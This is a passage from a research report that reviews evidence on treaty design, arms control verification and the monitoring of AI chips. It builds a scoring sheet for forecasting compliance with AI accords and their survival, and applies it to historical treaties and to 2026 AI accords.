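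Researchers disagree about whether outside events explain why international organisations die. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause, but Debre and Dijkstra found that outside pressures such as wars and economic crises did not explain which organisations died. They note that her earlier dataset lacks yearly information, which makes it harder to follow changing conditions, but their own sample is much smaller. In a later article, *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Debre and Dijkstra found that major organisations dissolve far less often than minor ones, though they identified 21 major ones that had died since 1815.

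### Arms control agreements

Studies of arms control come closest to what a treaty limiting AI would attempt, but they are the smallest and least certain. Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), compared 29 agreements that had entered into force. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts cases by their features, to look for combinations that accompanied lasting more than 24 years.

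Long-lived agreements tended to include at least one nuclear-armed state. Long life was also associated with having a dispute body and, surprisingly, with having no verification. The verification result probably reflects what the agreements required. Seventeen of the 29 had no verification, including the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, two voluntary arrangements on nuclear exports that had lasted 47 and 46 years. Most agreements with verification were between Washington and Moscow, where distrust and the temptation to cheat were greater. The 24-year cut-off is also a problem, because several agreements were too recent to have reached it. Budlong also counted a treaty as still in force if a later one had absorbed it.

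Budlong cites 2019 work by Andrew Reddie, which found a substantial risk of non-compliance in arms control agreements with no verification and a similar risk in those with the most intrusive kind, in which one party can demand an inspection of a suspected site. Budlong takes this as a hint that there may be an ideal level of verification between the two. An explanation at least as likely is that governments demand the most intrusive inspections from the rivals they trust least.

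William Lippert has studied limits on conventional forces in Europe, such as troops and tanks. In one article, Lippert (2024) scored 19 agreements on nine variables and found only a low correlation between success and delegation to a body that carries the agreement out. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert 2024) considers delegation together with other conditions. Its appendix implies that about 21 percent of agreements with delegation fell short of success, against 46 percent of those without. About 53 percent of agreements that capped national forces fell short, against 24 percent of those that did not. These shares are approximate because Lippert graded success by degree, and reclassifying two or three agreements would change them noticeably. Caps also require more of governments than most other terms do, which may explain their poor record.

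### The evidence by feature

The table combines these results with the evidence on single features from earlier sections. Few researchers measure compliance directly, so several entries in the compliance column come from studies of effectiveness. Cells marked "theory only" are not based on any measurement.

| Feature | Measured relation to compliance | Measured relation to survival | Strength of evidence | Conditions |
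|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | Rivers were cleaner under binding agreements but not under non-binding ones; elsewhere, states kept binding rules at best marginally better | Senate-approved American treaties outlasted executive agreements; ratified alliances were not clearly safer from violation | Moderate for compliance, weak for survival | Parties are able to carry out the duty |
| Precision | Theory only: exact wording exposes a breach | Debre and Dijkstra found no benefit from flexible terms, including loose mandates | Weak | Others can observe the conduct and respond |
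| Monitoring | Mixed: tankers obeyed the rules that inspectors could easily check, but oversight and transparency showed no link with results outside trade | Arms control agreements without verification lasted longer, probably because they asked less | Moderate for compliance, weak for survival | Parties are tempted to cheat, and someone will act on what monitors find |
| Dispute settlement | Complaint procedures showed no link with results outside trade; joint commissions went with longer peace | Positive for ceasefires and arms control | Weak to moderate | Parties still want the agreement to work |
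| Penalties | Positive outside trade and finance, no difference within them | Guarantees by outside states went with longer peace | Moderate for compliance, weak for survival | Someone is willing to impose them on a strong state |
| Standing body | Weak positive link in European arms control | Organisations with larger secretariats died less often | Weak for compliance, moderate for survival | The body has its own staff |
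| Escape clause | Mixed in trade; governments with weak courts abused emergency clauses | No effect found among organisations | Weak | Using the clause has a price or a reviewer, and the harm is reversible |
| Fixed term | No link with violation of alliances | More renegotiation; the treaty ends on its date unless renewed | Strong on timing, moderate on renegotiation | Parties still want to cooperate at the end date |
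| Withdrawal terms | Theory only: notice removes the gain from sudden exit | They set the earliest lawful exit; no study shows that strict terms make exit rarer | Strong on timing, weak on frequency | The departing government follows the clause |
| Links to other issues | 62 percent lower hazard of violation in alliances | 32 percent lower hazard of an early end | Moderate | A state loses the linked benefits if it leaves |
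| Number of members | Treaties from smaller forums had larger effects | Organisations with large, varied memberships lasted longer | Moderate | The states whose conduct matters most are inside |

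## A scoring sheet for AI accords

A design feature helps only if it addresses an obstacle the parties face, so a forecaster should identify the cooperation problem before giving an accord credit for its clauses. For AI, that problem depends mainly on how tempting it is to cheat, how easily a party can hide it, how fast the technology changes and how much of the work private companies do.

### Temptation and the cost of being watched

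Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that could secretly arm and a rival that watches it. Under a deal, the rival offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Leaving out discounting, the deal can deter cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the would-be cheater above what it would get with no deal. G is the gain from being newly armed, and k is the cost of trying. The term in brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the rival detects it or because it succeeds.

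Suppose S is 20, G is 50 and k is 2. If secret arming has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, the rival needs at least a 25 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 40 percent, the rival needs at least an 83 percent chance. Fast programmes therefore need much closer monitoring. Limits also need much closer monitoring when a small amount of cheating would be decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that a technically advanced state needs closer monitoring under a total ban on nuclear weapons than under a limit of a hundred. By the same reasoning, a halt to frontier AI development needs closer monitoring than a duty to test new models.

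Closer monitoring can endanger the inspected country, because inspectors who can confirm its compliance may also learn where it is weak. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Suppose any inspection regime with a detection chance above 60 percent would reveal enough to make an attack or a rapid build-up worthwhile. A deal would still be possible for the slower programme, with detection between 25 and 60 percent, but not for the faster one.

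After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled both his personal security and the concealment of weapons programmes. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because inspectors would have seen how weak its defences were. The naval powers could limit battleships without inspections because spies could count the ships, but not detect small excesses in tonnage.

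The third setting, the Cold War, shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. The final treaty gave inspectors access to fewer sites. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

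The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is probably common. But much of the evidence comes from officials' statements about inspections, and officials who opposed a deal for other reasons could have used secrecy as an excuse. According to New Books Network (2026), Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

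### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. They rate 24 weapons technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Some technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to identify | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Best prospects for agreement | 16 cases, including warships. States limit inspections to protect secrets |
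| Military use hard to identify | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. A "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe consider flawed because of its serious verification problems. They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, because an inspector might have to examine a system's inner workings to learn its purpose, which could expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest rules on behaviour instead, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

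Their forecast is about AI systems and algorithms, but an accord could limit the chips that developers need to train large models, which are physical objects made by a few companies. The dataset offers little evidence about that approach, because Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors. They add that no international agreement limits the technologies they excluded, partly because states had little to gain from restraint.

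Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide chip control into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing chips at hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. Satellites reliably find only data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located the data centres for only 15 percent of the total. A wider search would find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources.

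States also need to know what the chips at a monitored site are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check, each of which could work largely on its own. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably get around the technical methods until engineers had made substantial progress on them. The other three are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

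*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace the technical tools until they are ready. This makes the trade-off worse, because the inspections available soonest also reveal the most.

### Fast change and private developers

Suppose that training a forbidden model takes 80,000 H100s today and that better methods halve that number every year. After three years it takes 10,000, about the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find, and after four it takes 5,000. If the accord kept its original limit, it would then allow the models it was meant to prevent, but lowering the limit would make it harder to enforce.

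Governments could try to restrict the research that produces better methods, but this is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at large scale. Confirming them takes more chips, which makes the research easier to detect.

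Most of this work takes place in private companies, while a treaty directly binds only governments. Scher separates three possible violators: a secret state project, a known company that generally obeys the law, and a researcher working with few resources. A government that wants to comply can do much to keep the known company in compliance. The United States, for example, has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Such inspectors would not reveal a secret project run by the government itself.

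Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough to make monitoring conceivable. But if AI systems come to do most of the research, the number of human researchers will matter much less, because software is easy to copy and hard to find.

| Question about the accord | If the answer is yes, look for |
|---|---|
| Would a party gain by breaking the duty while others kept it? | Monitoring and penalties |
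| Can a party hide the conduct from other states? | Monitoring that protects unrelated secrets |
| Will the technical limits soon be out of date? | A quick way to revise them |
| Do companies do the restricted work? | A stated duty on governments to control them |

An accord on a common reporting format may get a "yes" on only the last two questions, while a cap on frontier training would get a "yes" on four.

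### The eight items

The scoring sheet is original to this report, and no researcher has tested it. Its eight items are based on the evidence about single features and combinations of features, and each is worth 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding | Binding, but the main duty asks only for effort or depends on circumstances | Binding, with a firm main duty | Both |
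| Precision | Nobody could tell whether a party had complied | The text identifies the conduct but leaves important terms open | Figures, dates or definitions settle most cases, and the text states any duty to control companies | Compliance |
| Monitoring | None, or reports that nobody checks | Someone reviews the reports, or parties rely on their own satellites and intelligence | Outside inspectors or instruments regularly check the restricted conduct | Compliance |
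| Disputes and penalties | Consultation only | A body hears complaints, or a penalty exists that a major party can block or avoid | A body that no violator can block may find a breach and impose a stated loss | Both |
| Standing body | None | A joint commission, regular meetings or a small secretariat | A permanent organisation with its own staff | Both |
| Escape clause | A party may suspend the main duty on its own judgement, or keep lasting gains from a suspension | No escape clause | Suspension has a time limit and a price or reviewer, and its effects are reversible | Both |
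| Term and revision | The accord or its main limits end within the forecast period, with no agreed way to extend them | The accord can last the whole period, but revision is slow or an extension is uncertain | The accord lasts the whole period, and parties can update its limits without each ratifying the change | Survival |
| Withdrawal terms | Exit without notice | Notice required | At least a year's notice, plus a waiting period or duties that outlast exit | Survival |

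Six items count towards compliance and six towards survival, so each score has a maximum of 12. Precision and monitoring do not count towards survival because nobody has shown whether they help or hurt it. Term and withdrawal do not count towards compliance because no measurement clearly links either to compliance.

The scorer should use the text and any formal decisions in force on the date of the forecast, and judge only the duty the forecasting question covers, because a treaty can have an exact rule on reporting and a vague one on safety. A treaty with no withdrawal clause gets 1 point for withdrawal, because the default under treaty law is twelve months' notice where exit is allowed at all. A non-binding accord with no provision on suspension gets 1 point for the escape clause, because the item for legal form already reflects the freedom its parties have.

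The diagnosis affects the scoring in two ways. First, the scorer leaves out any feature the accord doesn't need and gives the score as a share of the remaining points. An accord on reporting formats, for example, should not lose points for having no inspectors. Second, if parties are strongly tempted to cheat and can hide it, a zero for monitoring should lower the compliance forecast whatever the total score, because a secretariat and exact wording cannot make up for a lack of monitoring.

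Compliance and survival are scored separately because some features help one and not the other. For example, an accord could get full marks for monitoring and still let a party withdraw immediately.

### Why the items have equal weights

The sheet gives its eight items equal weight because no study estimates the effects of all eight on the same outcome. Researchers have measured different features against different outcomes, such as river pollution, broken alliances and the death of organisations, so any unequal weights would be guesses. Monitoring and penalties probably deserve more weight where cheating is tempting, but the evidence doesn't show how much more. Equal weights also make it harder for forecasters to adjust the sheet until it gives the answer they already favour.

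Equal weighting is still a choice, and a forecaster can test how much the ranking depends on it by doubling the weight of the items that seem most important. If two accords swap places, their scores don't justify ranking one above the other. Differences of one or two points rarely mean much, since two careful readers could disagree by that much when scoring the same accord.

### From a survival score to a probability

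Nyarko's working paper puts the chance of ending at 50 percent for an executive agreement and 15 percent for a comparable Senate-approved treaty. These figures illustrate the conversion, which has four steps.

1. Convert each chance, p, into a cumulative hazard with H = −ln(1 − p). The results are 0.693 and 0.163.
2. Divide the second by the first. The hazard ratio is about 0.23.
3. Halve the logarithm of the ratio to allow for selection effects, which is the same as taking its square root. The adjusted ratio is about 0.48.
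4. Multiply 0.693 by 0.48 and convert the result back with p = 1 − exp(−H). The chance of ending is about 28 percent.

The stronger form therefore lowers the forecast from 50 percent to 28 percent rather than 15. Halving the logarithm is a judgement, and an even larger correction might be right. In the dispute over the IMF's Article VIII, a raw gap of 50 percentage points shrank to between 10 and 24 once researchers allowed for differences between the states. The starting figures of 50 and 15 percent are also too far apart, because they are cumulative hazards rather than probabilities. Converted to probabilities, they become 39 and 14 percent, and the same steps then give a forecast of 24 percent.

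This comparison is between two forms of agreement, and nobody has measured the effect of moving from 0 to 12 on the sheet. A cautious assumption is that the full move has no larger effect than the adjusted ratio of 0.48, which means each extra point multiplies the hazard by about 0.94.

| Survival score | Chance of ending, if a score of 0 means 50 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 6 | 38% |
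| 9 | 33% |
| 12 | 28% |

The eight features together may matter more than legal form alone. A small adjustment is still safer until someone has better data, because planned expiry probably explains part of the gap between the two American forms, and treaties that are strong on one feature are often strong on others.

A real forecast should start from the record of similar accords, not from 50 percent. Suppose 20 percent of them ended within ten years and they typically score 6. An accord that scores 9 would then have about a 17 percent chance of ending in that time, and one that scores 3 about 24 percent. If an accord is due to expire within the forecast period, the forecaster should estimate the chance of renewal directly instead of using a hazard ratio.

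The compliance score cannot be converted in a similar way, because no study gives the chance of a breach at two known levels of design. It can help rank accords that address the same problem, or justify moving a base rate by a few points.

### Four trial cases

The table scores four well-known accords at the time they took effect, using a forecast period of ten years.

| Item | Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | INF Treaty (1988) | Iran nuclear deal (2016) | Montreal Protocol (1989) |
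|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Precision | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Disputes and penalties | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Standing body | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Escape clause | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Term and revision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Withdrawal terms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Compliance score** | **5 of 12** | **8 of 12** | **7 of 12** | **8 of 12** |
| **Survival score** | **6 of 12** | **6 of 12** | **3 of 12** | **9 of 12** |

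**Biological Weapons Convention.** NTI's *BTWC Text* (1972) contains a firm but vaguely defined ban. Parties may not hold biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, but the text gives no figures. It provides for no inspections. A party can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty has no end date, and a party can leave on three months' notice.

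The British draft had included on-site verification, as *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its weapons programme, which came to include 40 to 50 facilities and violated the treaty from the day it took effect. The American and British governments learned much of this only after the director of one facility defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Russian officials later denied it had been offensive.

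The low compliance score and the zero for monitoring are consistent with the idea that weak monitoring goes with poor compliance. But inspections might not have changed Soviet conduct, because the Soviet Union might have refused to sign a treaty that included them. The convention has also lasted well, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties. Weak monitoring may have helped it survive, since a government that can cheat in secret has little need to withdraw.

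The **INF Treaty** banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by the 1991 deadline, according to NATO. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10. Inspections ended in 2001, which would reduce the monitoring score to 1 and the compliance score to 7. A joint commission could discuss disputes but could not rule on them.

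*U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), a US government statement reposted by Equipo Nizkor, dates Russia's violation to at least the mid-2000s. The end of inspections may have made cheating easier, but inspectors could visit only designated sites and might have missed a new missile developed elsewhere. MTV Lebanon's *U.S. pulls out of Soviet-era nuclear missile pact with Russia* reports that Russia said the missile's range put it outside the treaty. The treaty set an exact range limit, but no outside body could settle whether the missile exceeded it.

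The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. It had lasted 31 years. The sheet gives it the same survival score as the Biological Weapons Convention, which is still in force, so the score would not have helped a forecaster predict which one would survive.

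**Iran nuclear deal.** In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was non-binding, but its terms were exact. For example, it limited Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iranian sites. If a participant believed another was significantly failing to meet its commitments, it could stop meeting its own after a short dispute process. Some important limits were due to expire within ten years.

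The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran kept to the main limits until 2019. The two scores fit this sequence quite well. However, the deal treated its participants very differently. Any of them could start a veto-proof process to restore UN sanctions on Iran, but nothing comparable applied to the United States. A forecaster should score a text this uneven separately for each major party.

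The **Montreal Protocol** set dated limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Parties could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without each ratifying the change. A party could give notice to leave only four years after taking on the main duties, and then had to wait another year. Parties report their production and trade every year, and scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 researchers reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned gas. Other researchers later traced the rise largely to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

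By the mid-1990s the parties had added a compliance committee, a fund with its own staff, and exemptions for essential uses, subject to review. These changes would raise the compliance score to 11 and the survival score to 12. The protocol has eliminated almost all use of the main chemicals it set out to ban, and every UN member has joined. But it succeeded partly because its problem was easier. As Downs and colleagues noted, the original cuts required little of polluters, and the later fund paid many poorer countries to comply.

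If monitoring and penalties count double, the Biological Weapons Convention still comes last for compliance, with 6 points out of 16, and the other three accords tie at 10. The sheet therefore separates the convention, which scored zero for monitoring, from the other three but does not reliably rank those three.

Four hand-picked cases can illustrate the sheet but not validate it, especially since their outcomes were known before anyone wrote the scoring anchors. A proper test would have coders score a random sample of agreements, such as the one Koremenos drew, without knowing the outcomes, and would then compare the scores with what the parties did.

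## Scoring existing AI accords

By the end of 2026, governments and companies had signed four prominent accords on AI. The Council of Europe's convention is a human rights treaty, and an agreement signed in Shanghai founds a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Paris Call is a declaration by governments and companies, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary company commitments. The convention and the Paris Call can be scored on all eight items from their texts. The other two can be scored only from news reports, so the items that depend on exact wording, which are most of them, are left unscored. The forecast period is ten years, as in the trial cases.

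### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, which aims to keep AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention sets no limits on the size or abilities of models. The *Explanatory Report* (Council of Europe, 2024) says that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

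The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no other ratification among the 21 signatories. Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Fifteen members have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and any other member would have to sign before it could ratify.

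The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts at the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified in early December 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027.

A forecast of the convention's survival therefore depends on whether it enters into force and whether it then lasts. Suppose it has a 70 percent chance of entering into force by the end of 2028 and, if it does, a 95 percent chance of still being in force in 2036. Leaving out the possibility that it enters into force after 2028, the chance that it will be in force in 2036 is about 67 percent (0.70 × 0.95). The survival score helps estimate only whether the convention will last, and here whether it enters into force matters more. The scores below assume that the convention is in force. Until it is, its main duties bind nobody, and its legal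 form would score 0.

**Private companies.** Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The duty is looser for other companies, including most AI developers. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from these companies' activities, either by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare how it will do this, and can change its declaration at any time.

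Norway chose to apply the convention's main chapters, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the chapters through its AI Act, which it adopted two years before ratifying the convention. The EU will probably comply, but mostly by enforcing a law it already had, so its compliance will be weak evidence that the convention changed anything.

The word "shall" makes the duty mandatory, but what it requires depends on each party's choice, so legal form gets 1 point. A scorer could defend 2, because the convention also forbids almost all reservations. The only reservation it allows lets a federal state limit what it promises on behalf of its constituent states.

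The wording is also stronger in some articles than in others. Parties "shall ensure" that people have procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects their rights. They need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. For uses they consider incompatible with human rights, they must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" but do not have to adopt either.

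The convention scores 1 on precision. It lists what a party's risk rules must include, such as documenting risks and, "where appropriate", testing systems before their first use, but it contains no thresholds. If a party chooses "other appropriate measures", observers have little to check, and 0 would be a reasonable score for that party.

**National security and research.** Much of frontier AI development falls outside the convention. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of [their] national security interests". It also does not cover research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very capable model without the convention applying to the training.

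These exclusions make the convention shallower, which the scoring sheet doesn't measure. The national security exclusion also makes the escape-clause item harder to score. Because the exclusion is permanent, the convention has no escape clause in the strict sense and gets 1. But the convention doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a project really concerns national security. If a government could relabel a commercial model as a security project whenever the rules became inconvenient, that would be much like suspending the duty on its own judgement. A scorer who expected this could give 0.

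Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and "periodically thereafter". It must also have at least one independent national body to oversee compliance. Monitoring scores 1 because the conference can use the reports to identify problems, but it falls short of 2 because no outside inspector visits developers and each party picks its own overseer.

Parties that disagree about the convention must seek a settlement through "negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". No international body can find a party in breach, so the convention scores 0 on disputes and penalties. A generous scorer might give 1, because people must be able to complain to a national authority about AI systems that affect their rights. The conference can also restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations of its basic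 principles, but that penalty is not directly connected with AI.

The conference gets 1 as a standing body. It has no fixed timetable, and the Council of Europe's secretary general convenes it "whenever necessary" or when a majority of parties asks. Another scorer might give 2 because the Council's permanent, professional secretariat supports the conference, although the secretariat's staff do not work only for the convention.

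**Revision and exit.** The convention scores 1 for term and revision because it has no end date but is slow to amend, since "all Parties" must accept an amendment before it takes effect. It also scores 1 for withdrawal terms. A party can give notice "at any time" and is released on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a government that gave notice on 10 January would leave on 1 May.

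The convention is also hard for some countries to join. Once it is in force, a country that is not in the Council of Europe and did not help draft the convention can join only by invitation, and every existing party must consent to the invitation. That could keep China out even if its government wanted to join.

The convention scores 5 out of 12 for compliance and the same for survival. The compliance score counts inspectors and penalties, and one reason to include them is that Poirier and Hoffman linked enforcement to better results in treaties outside trade and finance. A scorer might still find the score too harsh, because a government that lets AI violate its own citizens' rights does little direct harm to other governments, so they have less reason to want inspectors or penalties. Leaving out both items would raise the score to 4 out of 8.

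The score also depends on which duty the forecaster asks about. The duty to file a first report is firm and has a two-year deadline, so legal form and precision both get 2. Monitoring is unnecessary, because the conference will know if a report is late. The duty scores 6 out of 10, compared with 5 out of 12 for the duty to address risks from private companies. A forecaster can therefore answer "yes" more safely to "Will Norway file its first report on time?" than to "Will Norway control its AI developers as the convention requires?"

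### The Paris Call

The leaders of nine governments and the chief executives of nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

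The text scores 0 for legal form. It doesn't state its legal status, so a scorer has to infer it from the form. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes it as a "call", and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes it as a "joint declaration". It has no terms on ratification or entry into force, and companies signed it alongside governments, which they would not normally do with a treaty.

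The signatories' commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". In a country without any, a company would have nothing to comply with.

Other passages express only an attitude. Developers "acknowledge the risk" that people will strip the safeguards from openly available models, and governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. Nobody can breach a promise to acknowledge something. The commitments that a forecaster could build a question on are fewer:

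- Developers will disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" and support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Developers will have ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use".
- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
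- Governments will offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

The non-binding accord's shutdown commitment covers the training of frontier models, which the Council of Europe treaty mostly leaves out. The commitment may still require little change from a company that already has shutdown controls.

The commitment on disclosure and outside evaluation is the best one to score, because it concerns what outsiders can learn about dangerous models. It scores 1 for precision because the text identifies the conduct but sets no dates, does not define a frontier model, and lets each company decide which risks it "knows". A strict scorer could give 0, because developers need to support evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company that has never let outsiders test its models could claim to be complying.

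Monitoring is another close call. The text earns 1 because it refers to oversight by national authorities and to "independent third-party evaluation", and because a public repository would let anyone compare results. But 0 is also defensible, because the text doesn't assign anyone to check whether the signatories keep their promises or provide for scrutiny of the governments.

The accord scores 0 on disputes and penalties because its text has no procedure for either. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the accord lacks means of enforcement, and on this item the group is right.

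The signatories also agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This does not create a body, so that item gets 0. A generous scorer might give 1 by counting an existing international network on AI measurement and evaluation, whose role the signatories recognised.

The escape clause gets 1, because the accord is non-binding and has no provision on suspension. Phrases such as "where appropriate" don't lower this score, because they already took a point off the accord's score for precision. Term and revision also get 1, because the text has neither an end date nor a procedure for updating it. Another scorer could give 2, since nobody has to ratify a new version. Withdrawal gets 0, because a signatory can leave just by announcing it.

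The Paris Call scores 3 out of 12 for compliance and 2 out of 12 for survival. Converting the survival score into a probability that the accord will end would suggest too much accuracy, because the research on hazard rates covers treaties, alliances and organisations rather than declarations. A declaration like this also seldom ends on a definite date. More often, governments stop mentioning it and no one records its end. It would be better to ask whether the public repository will be open by a certain date. Anyone could check the answer, although the accord sets no deadline and a delay would not break its terms.

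### The White House Accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) explains that a separate executive order, signed the same day, made "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI. Cancelling that order would therefore not by itself end the accord.

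The "morally binding" accord on superintelligence is not an international accord, because only one government signed it. The scoring sheet relies on research about states, which, unlike companies, have no authority above them to make them keep a promise. Congress could turn the accord's commitments into law, and according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories left that possibility open. A forecaster can use the sheet to describe the accord, but base rates from treaties may not apply to it.

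Legal form is the only item that can be scored from news reports alone. webindia123 calls the accord "morally binding", and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) says it creates no legally binding rules. These descriptions are compatible, and both lead to a score of 0, so neither total can exceed 10 out of 12.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as instructions to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The accord also provides for independent audits, which somewhat reduce the self-policing. How much they reduce it, and how the accord scores on monitoring, depends on what the auditors can examine. The accord deserves 2 if they can regularly examine models and training runs, but 1 if they only review company documents.

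The other items depend on similar details:

- **Precision:** whether the text defines who counts as an outside auditor, and which models the controls cover.
- **Disputes and penalties:** what happens after a failed audit. If the company's own board is the only one to learn of it, the score is 0.
- **Escape clause:** whether a company may suspend its controls when it judges that a competitor is getting ahead.
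- **Term and withdrawal:** whether the commitments have an end date, and whether a company must give notice before dropping them.

The score for a standing body is also uncertain. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) describes a government task force that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The accord would earn 1 point if the task force has a lasting role in carrying it out. But Trump announced the task force five days after the signing, and a later president could dissolve it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a ten-year forecast has to cover at least one president who did not sign the accord.

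### The World AI Cooperation Organization

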